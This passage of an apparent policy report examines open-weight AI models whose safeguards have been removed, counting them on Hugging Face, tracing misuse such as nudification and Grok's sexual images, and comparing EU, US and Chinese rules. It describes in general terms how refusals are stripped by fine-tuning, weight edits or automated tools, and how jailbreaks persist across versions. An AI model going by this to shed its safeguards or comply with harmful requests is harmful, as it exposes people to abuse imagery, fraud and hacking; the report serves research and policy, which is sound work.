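A fixed threshold limits the creep. OpenAI required gpt-oss to stay below its High capability threshold regardless of what rival models could do, so the comparison with those models was an extra condition and could not have justified the release alone. A developer that relies only on the comparison has no set capability level at which it must stop releasing models openly.

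Measuring a model against the closed frontier creates a similar problem. Tse and colleagues propose lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for open-weight models well below that frontier. But the frontier keeps rising, and so does the capability of models that trail it. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier but matched GPT-5.2, which was much more capable than o3, the model OpenAI had used for comparison ten months earlier. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress calls for a different threshold.

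## Modified and lightly guarded models in use

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see most of what people do with them, but many altered copies reappear publicly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models there carried tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These made up about 0.2% of the more than 2.9 million models that *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reported on the site that month.

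"Abliterated" models have been edited to stop them refusing requests. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put their number at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

### What the surveys counted

Searching by tag misses any model whose uploader didn't tag it, so researchers have tried other methods. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced how models were derived from one another and inferred which ones lacked safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) ran keyword searches and used GPT-5 to sort the results.

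| Survey | Data up to | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Early 2025 | 11,598 | Models that probably lack safeguards, including some that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text-generating models with matching keywords |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | 11,635 | 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies |

Most of these entries are compressed copies of other models. Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and about three quarters of the models in Lin and colleagues' survey were compressed copies. The figure of 3,471 is probably the closest to the number of deliberately altered models. It is still rough, because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand and the survey did not cover private collections or other model-sharing sites.

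The number of original modified models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025.

The labels on these models are mostly accurate. When Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

### Small models, with some large exceptions

Most modified models are small enough to run on a good laptop. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's survey was about 8 billion. These models are weak by current standards, as are those used in most of the fine-tuning experiments.

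People mostly modify popular models. Meta's Llama family accounts for about half of modified Western models, and Alibaba's Qwen for 80% of modified Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new entries rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%. Garcia and colleagues attribute the rise to Qwen's wide availability and see no sign that people prefer Chinese models for modification.

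Some of the newest modified models are much stronger. Stokel-Walker found altered versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 on Hugging Face, some of them advertised by their uploaders for cyberattacks. He cites Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and complied with every harmful request in a separate set once its safeguards were removed. GLM-5.3's predecessor had already matched a High-rated model on short cyber tasks, so some modified models may be at or above OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity.

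### How Hugging Face applies its rules

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also prohibits sexual content that is made without consent or involves minors. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to reduce the risk of others using it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to the archived text in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content or close accounts that break the rules.

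It is less clear whether the policy forbids removing a model's refusals. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation, while Stokel-Walker points out that a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for attacks. In practice, the wording of the listing seems to matter a great deal. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other models, described only as "unrestricted" or "abliterated", stayed up. One of them was another version of GLM-5.3 that, by the uploader's account, refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

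A rule that depends on stated purpose is easy to evade, since an uploader can change the description without changing the weights. The code-sharing site GitHub tries to reduce this problem by examining a project in context, including how its makers configure it, what it links to and what support they offer. This takes more work per case, and moderators have less to examine in a model's weights than in a program's code.

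According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts against uncensored models only when users report them. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that each report about a model opens a public discussion. Only 16.5% of the models in Lin and colleagues' survey carried the site's "Not For All Audiences" label, which warns visitors but leaves the files available.

### Copies that outlast a listing

Removing a model's listing stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies people already have. Those copies work without an internet connection, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name.

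Much of the copying is routine. Several accounts on Hugging Face compress other people's models so that they will run on home computers, and three of these accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that Garcia and colleagues found. One producer published 192 modified models, and other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of them. Lin and colleagues found copies of a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms.

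One of the three large copying accounts, which had published 936 compressed models, later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files. Garcia and colleagues say copies of its models persist elsewhere but do not report how many. Because several accounts often compress the same original, losing one may not make a particular model much harder to find. Garcia and colleagues still argue that changes at a few large copying accounts would affect availability more than removing the many small producers.

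Announcing a ban can even increase copying. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai said it would ban models made to imitate real people. It gave the original uploaders a short notice period, which also gave everyone else time to save the files. Its users organised an archiving effort and uploaded the models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

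### Sexual images of real people

Sexual images of people who have not consented, which only baseline safeguards cover, are the best-documented harm from lightly guarded models.

Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the European nonprofit AI Forensics, studied Hugging Face's Spaces, which are free pages where visitors can run a model from their browser. Hugging Face supplies the computers, but whoever builds the page decides whether to add a filter. The researchers collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model inspect the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

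They then asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a woman in a picture they had generated with AI so that no real person was involved. Seven complied with a plain request. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people ask for, and did not advertise them as sexual. For a week, the Spaces recorded visitors' requests and returned an error message without making any image. Of the 1,081 requests left after the researchers removed duplicates, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, nearly always a woman. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, the target was a minor.

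This is unusually direct evidence of intent, because the visitors had no reason to think the page was a test. However, a language model classified the requests, humans checked only some of the results, and the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. People whose requests fail may also try several wordings, which would inflate the sexual share if people making sexual requests did so more often than people who wanted a background removed.

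### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter photographs of real people by typing a short request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures in which Grok had undressed children or put them in sexual positions. She reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, not from an official investigation.

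Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, citing "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission is also investigating. Ofcom's October update, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content* (2026), still refers to the Grok case as an investigation. Opening an investigation shows that a regulator took the reports seriously, but not how many images Grok made or which safeguards failed.

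X initially responded by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Account enforcement of this kind takes effect after the image exists and perhaps after others have shared it. A refusal or an output filter would have prevented the image.

The case shows that hosting a model guarantees little protection. Grok's operators controlled the model, the system around it and users' accounts, so they could have applied all the protections that an open-weight model lacks.

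### Fraud, hacking and self-harm

Evidence of fraud is plentiful, but it rarely shows which model was used. Millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram have appeared billions of times in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Some use AI-generated or altered content to impersonate public figures who supposedly got rich from an investment. The preliminary findings concern how Meta polices advertisements, and do not give the share of advertisements made with AI or show whether the scammers used modified models, hosted products or ordinary editing software.

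In research on cybercrime, Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a model without refusals. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad ends. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began around the time modified models became easy to install, before the automated tool for removing refusals appeared, so ease of installation may matter more than the number of models available.

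Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, found that criminal services used both open-weight models and older hosted models from OpenAI. The hosted models were better at writing malicious code and phishing emails than the two uncensored open-weight models it compared them with. A criminal may therefore prefer a capable hosted model with weak safeguards to a small open-weight one with none.

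These findings show that such models are available and that people are interested in them, but not that anyone has been harmed. Reports of individual misuse are mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also describes a forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was referred to a tool that removes refusals. Neither account shows that the model's answer was useful.

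Public cases involving self-harm mainly concern popular hosted chatbots, which some parents have accused of encouraging their children to harm themselves. There is little comparable evidence about modified models. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worries about how cheerfully they encourage people who have no one else to talk to. In their survey, Lin and colleagues found 237 models advertised as offering material on self-harm or mental health, a category that could include attempts at support.

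### Uses for models that don't refuse

Many people have good reasons to want a model without refusals. Security testers need to write and study attack code, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Of the applications that Garcia and colleagues found, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. The document tools probably do a lot of routine, automated work that a single needless refusal would interrupt.

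Defenders often have to show a model malicious material, which an overcautious model might decline to examine. *We Used AI to Catch the First Confirmed AI Agent Breach* (Gil, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the attack when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

A model can be useful for this kind of work without losing all its refusals. Bouchaud and Semenzin used Gemma 4, an ordinary open-weight model from Google, to sort the abusive requests they had collected so that their staff didn't have to read most of them. Hosted models also make fewer needless refusals than they used to, as OpenAI's biology tests showed. Vetted access covers some of the remaining need, but an independent researcher may not qualify for it or may not want to send private data to a company.

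The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals made an argument from principle to NPR, saying that a very small group of companies should not decide what is acceptable and that leaving unrestricted models to the powerful would entrench their position. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the security expert Alan Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals look for flaws, while the technology ethicist Catherine Flick thinks the benefits do not justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the modifications possible, would like people to be able to customise a model without stripping out every safeguard.

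### Downloads, private use and the missing comparison

Download counts are a poor measure of use because Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of modified models by September 2025. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Lin and colleagues' figures call for even more caution. Their survey implies about 179 million downloads in total, but ten models account for 47% of them. Most of the ten are ordinary releases that people download for many reasons. One is the original Mistral-7B, which had no safeguards to remove because it was released without any.

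Misuse on private computers mostly goes unseen, because researchers can find only the machines whose owners leave them open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,000 such machines in 130 countries, all running AI models outside the monitoring that hosted platforms provide by default. Nearly half let the model run code or reach other systems. Most of the owners may be doing nothing wrong, and the count excludes machines closed to the internet. Known cases of misuse therefore come disproportionately from people who boast about it, get caught or ask for help in public.

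It is hardest to establish what an offender could have done without the modified model. Someone who asks about explosives might have found the same answer with a search engine, and a skilled criminal can remove a model's safeguards without help. Woodward points out that making the modified model available to everyone still adds to what people can do, because most would never remove the safeguards themselves. The uplift is easiest to see with images. A person with no editing skill can now produce a realistic nude of a classmate in seconds from a photograph and a one-sentence prompt, which was not possible before.

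The record is also short. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) reported that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. At that time, people were mostly modifying small models. The altered copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 have circulated for only a few months.

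## Laws and policy proposals for models below thresholds

Most people who publish altered models on Hugging Face have no obligations under the laws written for frontier AI. Those laws apply to models based on the computing power used to train them, and sometimes on the developer's revenue. Small and modified models usually fall below both thresholds. Laws on abuse imagery, companion chatbots and defective products apply regardless of a model's capability.

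### Compute tests in three frontier laws

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk".

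A common approximation for training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is enough compute to make it general-purpose, but only about a fourteenth of the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

Some much larger models also fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, which did very badly in CAISI's jailbreak tests. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the designation isn't automatic.

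California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, set thresholds ten times higher.

| Law | Compute test | Company-size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | None | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumed), or designation | None | Test the model adversarially, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
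| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a more detailed framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

In California, a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must still publish basic information about it. Both state laws focus on catastrophes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

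These compute tests are separate from the capability thresholds that companies set for themselves. A model can be well above 10^26 FLOP and still below its developer's first capability threshold. California then requires the developer to follow its own framework, which may impose very few requirements on such a model.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level do not require the models to refuse any requests. Developers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, and developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these three requirements if anyone may use, modify and share the model without payment and the weights are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, requirements that mainly protect copyright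 holders.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 is the only European text that deals directly with tampering. It calls for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, but only for systemic-risk models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. As of January 2026, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not, though they still have to comply with the EU AI Act.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

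Under EU law, a model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider only if the change is significant. The Commission expects a change to be significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

A Commission spokesperson defended the rule in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, saying that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not face undue burdens for small changes. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

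The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how the modification affects its safeguards. Qi and colleagues broke Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, and direct edits to the weights need almost no training. A third of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model above would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to fine-tune it on 5 trillion tokens and far more than practically anyone uses to remove a model's refusals.

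The Commission does not treat compute as the only criterion, so it could in principle count the loss of a model's safeguards as a significant change. But even a modifier who becomes a provider generally has to document only the changes and the new training data. The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too.

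According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines make clear who is responsible for a model whose modification falls below the one-third threshold. The law firm reads them as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier sells the result under its own name or trademark. It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold.

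For commercial models, Orrick suggests contracts in which customers agree to report their changes and accept audits. This is much harder with open-weight models. A model loses the open-source exemption if its licence removes the right to use, modify or share it, although the Commission accepts narrow safety terms for especially dangerous uses. Developers are also unlikely to receive reports from people who remove a model's refusals and upload it under a pseudonym.

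### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), the Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal. The office takes complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model, and has a separate channel for whistleblowers.

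The AI Office has so far focused on frontier models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. In October, Euronews described lab incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These priorities are sensible, but they leave the rules for smaller models largely untested.

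Many of the models that people modify most are still in a grace period. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, including the original Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 releases. National regulators, who share enforcement of the Act's other rules, are behind schedule. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point, which was due in August 2025.

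The 10^25 figure is in dispute. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. By the following spring, tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising the threshold would move more models into the lighter regime. Even if it stays the same, a later model can be dangerous without reaching it, because developers keep getting more capability out of each unit of compute.

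The AI Omnibus, a law amending the EU AI Act, took effect on July 27. It postpones most duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring and medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also bans two kinds of abusive image generation.

New York weakened its law before it took effect. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. The version later agreed with the governor drops that prohibition and caps fines at $3 million. Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and a White House proposal would override them altogether. AGORA's *White House National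 Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), based on a July copy of the proposal, lists it as not yet enacted.

### A small firm that loses its model's refusals

In a hypothetical case, a firm with twelve employees downloads the 8-billion-parameter model described above, which has a free and open-source licence. It fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of customer-service conversations and sells the result under its own brand in France, California and New York. The training data is harmless, but the new model complies with half of the harmful requests that the original refused, and nobody at the firm checks for this.

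The fine-tuning took about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. To reach the one-third mark, the firm would have had to do 100,000 times as much.

| Law | What the original developer owes | What the small firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | A copyright policy and a training summary | Nothing under the compute test; possibly documentation of its changes, because it sells under its own name |
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Nothing for publishing the weights alone | The assistant must tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
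| California SB 53 | Nothing, because the model is below 10^26 FLOP | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing |

Starting from a more powerful model would change little for the firm. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute it uses or intends to use itself, so a company doesn't become one by lightly fine-tuning someone else's very large model. The original developer would have duties, but only for its own release.

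No one in this chain breaks a frontier law by selling an assistant that refuses only half the requests it used to refuse, and no one is required to test for that loss.

### Abuse imagery

The European Union's Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) notes that violations carry the AI Act's highest penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The bans apply regardless of compute, and the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover prohibited practices.

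A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant for such material. It also breaks the rule if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. The law's explanatory text lists refusal training, data cleaning, output filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Under that text, safeguards are measured against the state of the art and should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them.

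This comes closer than any of the frontier laws to requiring that a safeguard last. A jailbreak typed into a chat window clearly requires no technical modification, so a provider has to plan for it. Retraining a model on a large set of abusive images presumably does require one. The text is unclear on whether using a ready-made tool to strip a model's refusals with a few commands counts as a significant modification, since this changes the weights but takes no skill.

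AlgorithmWatch (2026), an advocacy group, had argued that careful providers, especially open-source ones, should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final law partly matches this position. It requires only reasonable safeguards, and the steps providers must take after reported misuse depend on how they released the system, but a jailbreak does not automatically excuse them.

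The rule could greatly affect the free image-editing pages on Hugging Face, very few of which check their output. Anyone offering such a page to the European public without a filter would now have trouble showing that its safeguards are adequate.

American federal law mostly targets intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing them a crime, even if they are AI-generated, but does not regulate the models that generate them. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

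### Companion chatbots and defective products

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is a machine. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law.

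California's SB 243 would not apply to a hypothetical firm that uses its chatbot only for customer service, because the law excludes such bots. If the firm sold a companion chatbot with the same weights, it would need a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and it could be in breach if the model lost its refusals.

A new EU product liability directive covers software, including AI, put on the market from December 9, 2026. Someone injured by an AI assistant could sue the firm that made it without proving negligence, and the firm could not avoid liability by blaming a free component. The claimant would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though a court can presume this in some technically complex cases. Developers who supply open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt.

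The directive covers death, injury (including psychological injury), damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A victim of a scam letter written by the assistant would have to rely on other law.

In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law and the courts. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would apply to the small firm because it modified a model.

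Liability gives a firm a financial reason to test its model before selling it, but only if the firm knows that harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals. Liability has much less effect on a hobbyist with no assets or an uploader nobody can identify.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making them binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically: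 "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Those standards could in principle cover cheap models as well as flagship ones. But the accord is about how large companies govern frontier AI, and neither the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models nor Hugging Face signed it.

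A separate federal process for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2, 2026, is less open to scrutiny. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies urged the president to publish the framework behind the process. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a process considers what happens to a model after someone removes its safeguards.

### China's rules for services and for weights

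China regulates services more strictly than weights. Its 2023 interim measures apply to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research that never reaches the public. Many providers must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets a numerical minimum for refusals, which no Western frontier law does, and applies it to models of any size. A service should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The forbidden subjects include political content that the state wants suppressed, so other countries are unlikely to copy the list.

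China's government promotes open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source communities, and China's July 2025 action plan for global AI governance calls for more open sharing. A national safety framework issued in September 2025 lists open-source models among its sources of risk, but none of these documents requires developers to test, before publishing a model's weights, whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning.

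A foreign user who downloads a Chinese model therefore gets its trained refusals but none of the filtering applied to it in China. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages and Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, apparently by their own choice.

### Minimum safeguards for all commercial models

Some proposals would extend duties to models below the frontier. The broadest would set minimum safeguards for every model a company sells, whatever its capability. Sellers would at least test the model's refusals after each fine-tuning or compression and fix publicly known jailbreaks.

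There is good evidence that the market does not ensure that safeguards persist. UK AISI jailbroke one model far faster for other harms than for biological misuse. A public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked on its successor. In some of Kadadekar's compressed model copies, an ordinary quality check would have missed the loss of refusals.

The test would only require running a few hundred prompts and reading the scores, but writing a good test is harder. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused direct requests but complied when jailbroken, could easily pass a 95% rule. A useful minimum standard would have to include some attacks and change them regularly, so an institution would have to maintain it.

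### Worst-case tests and staged access

Tse and colleagues want developers to test a model's capabilities after hostile fine-tuning before any open release. The argument is based on how easily refusals can be removed and on the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured, which widened with model size. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows that at least well-funded developers can do this.

Testing small models with hostile training would often be wasteful, because if a more capable open-weight model has stayed below a threshold after such training, a weaker one probably will too. The EU's Code of Practice already has a similar rule, which lets developers skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. This reasoning can fail because models do not rank in the same order on every skill, as Haiku 5.5's results on RNA sequences show.

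Staged access means releasing a model first to a few testers, then through a hosted service, and finally as weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) recommended it as one alternative to immediate open release. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, as did Z.AI with GLM-5.3. Staged access takes little effort and gives the developer time to reconsider, but a stage is useful only if the developer would stop after a bad result. Nobody has compared staged releases with immediate ones, so the evidence consists of examples.

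### Duties for platforms and tracing of copies

Regulators may want to target Hugging Face because it distributes so many models, and a few accounts there made about half of the compressed copies of modified models. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to act on reports of illegal content, but a model that does not refuse requests is not in itself illegal. A stronger rule could require platforms to check models that uploaders advertise as unrestricted, or to limit who can download them.

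The evidence on removing models from platforms is discouraging. Civitai's users moved its banned models to Hugging Face, where uploaders can avoid attention by changing a description. A platform has much more control over the free pages where visitors run models on its own computers. Of the proposals for platforms, filtering every image tool they host, as OpenAI does, is the best supported by the evidence. The people who use these pages are often those least able to run a model themselves.

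If a developer discovers a serious flaw in a model, tracing would help find the thousands of copies descended from it. Uploaders do not always state where a model came from, but Lin and colleagues worked out many of these relationships themselves, which suggests that a platform could do so routinely. Casper and colleagues count monitoring of the open-weight ecosystem among the field's open technical problems. Regulators could use tracing to see how far an altered model has spread, but it finds only public copies and cannot stop anyone from using them.

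### Defences outside the model

Anyone trying to build a biological weapon needs materials as well as advice. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer. This defence works equally well whether the advice came from a hosted model, a copy with its safeguards removed, or a textbook.

Screening of DNA orders currently has large gaps. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 filled them. AI also makes screening harder. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

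US rules issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders, and a May 2025 executive order called for revising those rules. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed an EU law that would make screening compulsory. These measures place no requirements on AI developers, so they appeal to people on both sides of the debate over open-weight models.

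Other domains also have defenses outside the model. Fixing software flaws quickly protects against hackers whichever model they use, and banks can hold suspicious transfers. Sexual images have no comparable defense because the harm is done once the picture circulates, which is one reason the EU chose to regulate the systems that generate them.

### The case against wider duties

Critics of wider duties argue that if regulation discouraged companies from publishing small models, it would cut off the research that might make safeguards last, without removing the copies already in circulation. Nearly everything known about how safeguards fail under fine-tuning comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers could not have run those experiments on Claude or GPT, and they cannot study a model's internal activity through a chat interface.

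Competition is another concern. Small firms, universities and countries without a frontier laboratory rely on open weights because they cannot train such models themselves. A duty that takes OpenAI a day to meet could take a twelve-person firm months. This would likely reduce the number of suppliers and leave a handful of companies to decide what everyone's software may output.

A local model also protects privacy in a way that a hosted one cannot, because a hospital, a law firm or a journalist with a confidential source can run it without sending data to anyone else. System-level safeguards depend on someone reading the traffic, so extending them to local models would mean either monitoring private computers or ending private use.

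Requiring developers to test models below the thresholds against well-funded attackers would most burden small developers, whose models are the least likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI used its own training system to simulate such an attacker on gpt-oss, and a small developer can't repeat that test.

The rules would also be easy to escape. Chinese models already make up about half of the new modified models on Hugging Face. If Western developers stopped publishing weights, users would switch to Chinese models, which have weaker safeguards according to CAISI's evidence. A strict national law could therefore make the average model in use less safe.

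In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting powerful models with widely available weights. It judged the danger by marginal risk, the harm that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing tools such as search engines already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not measured marginal risk.

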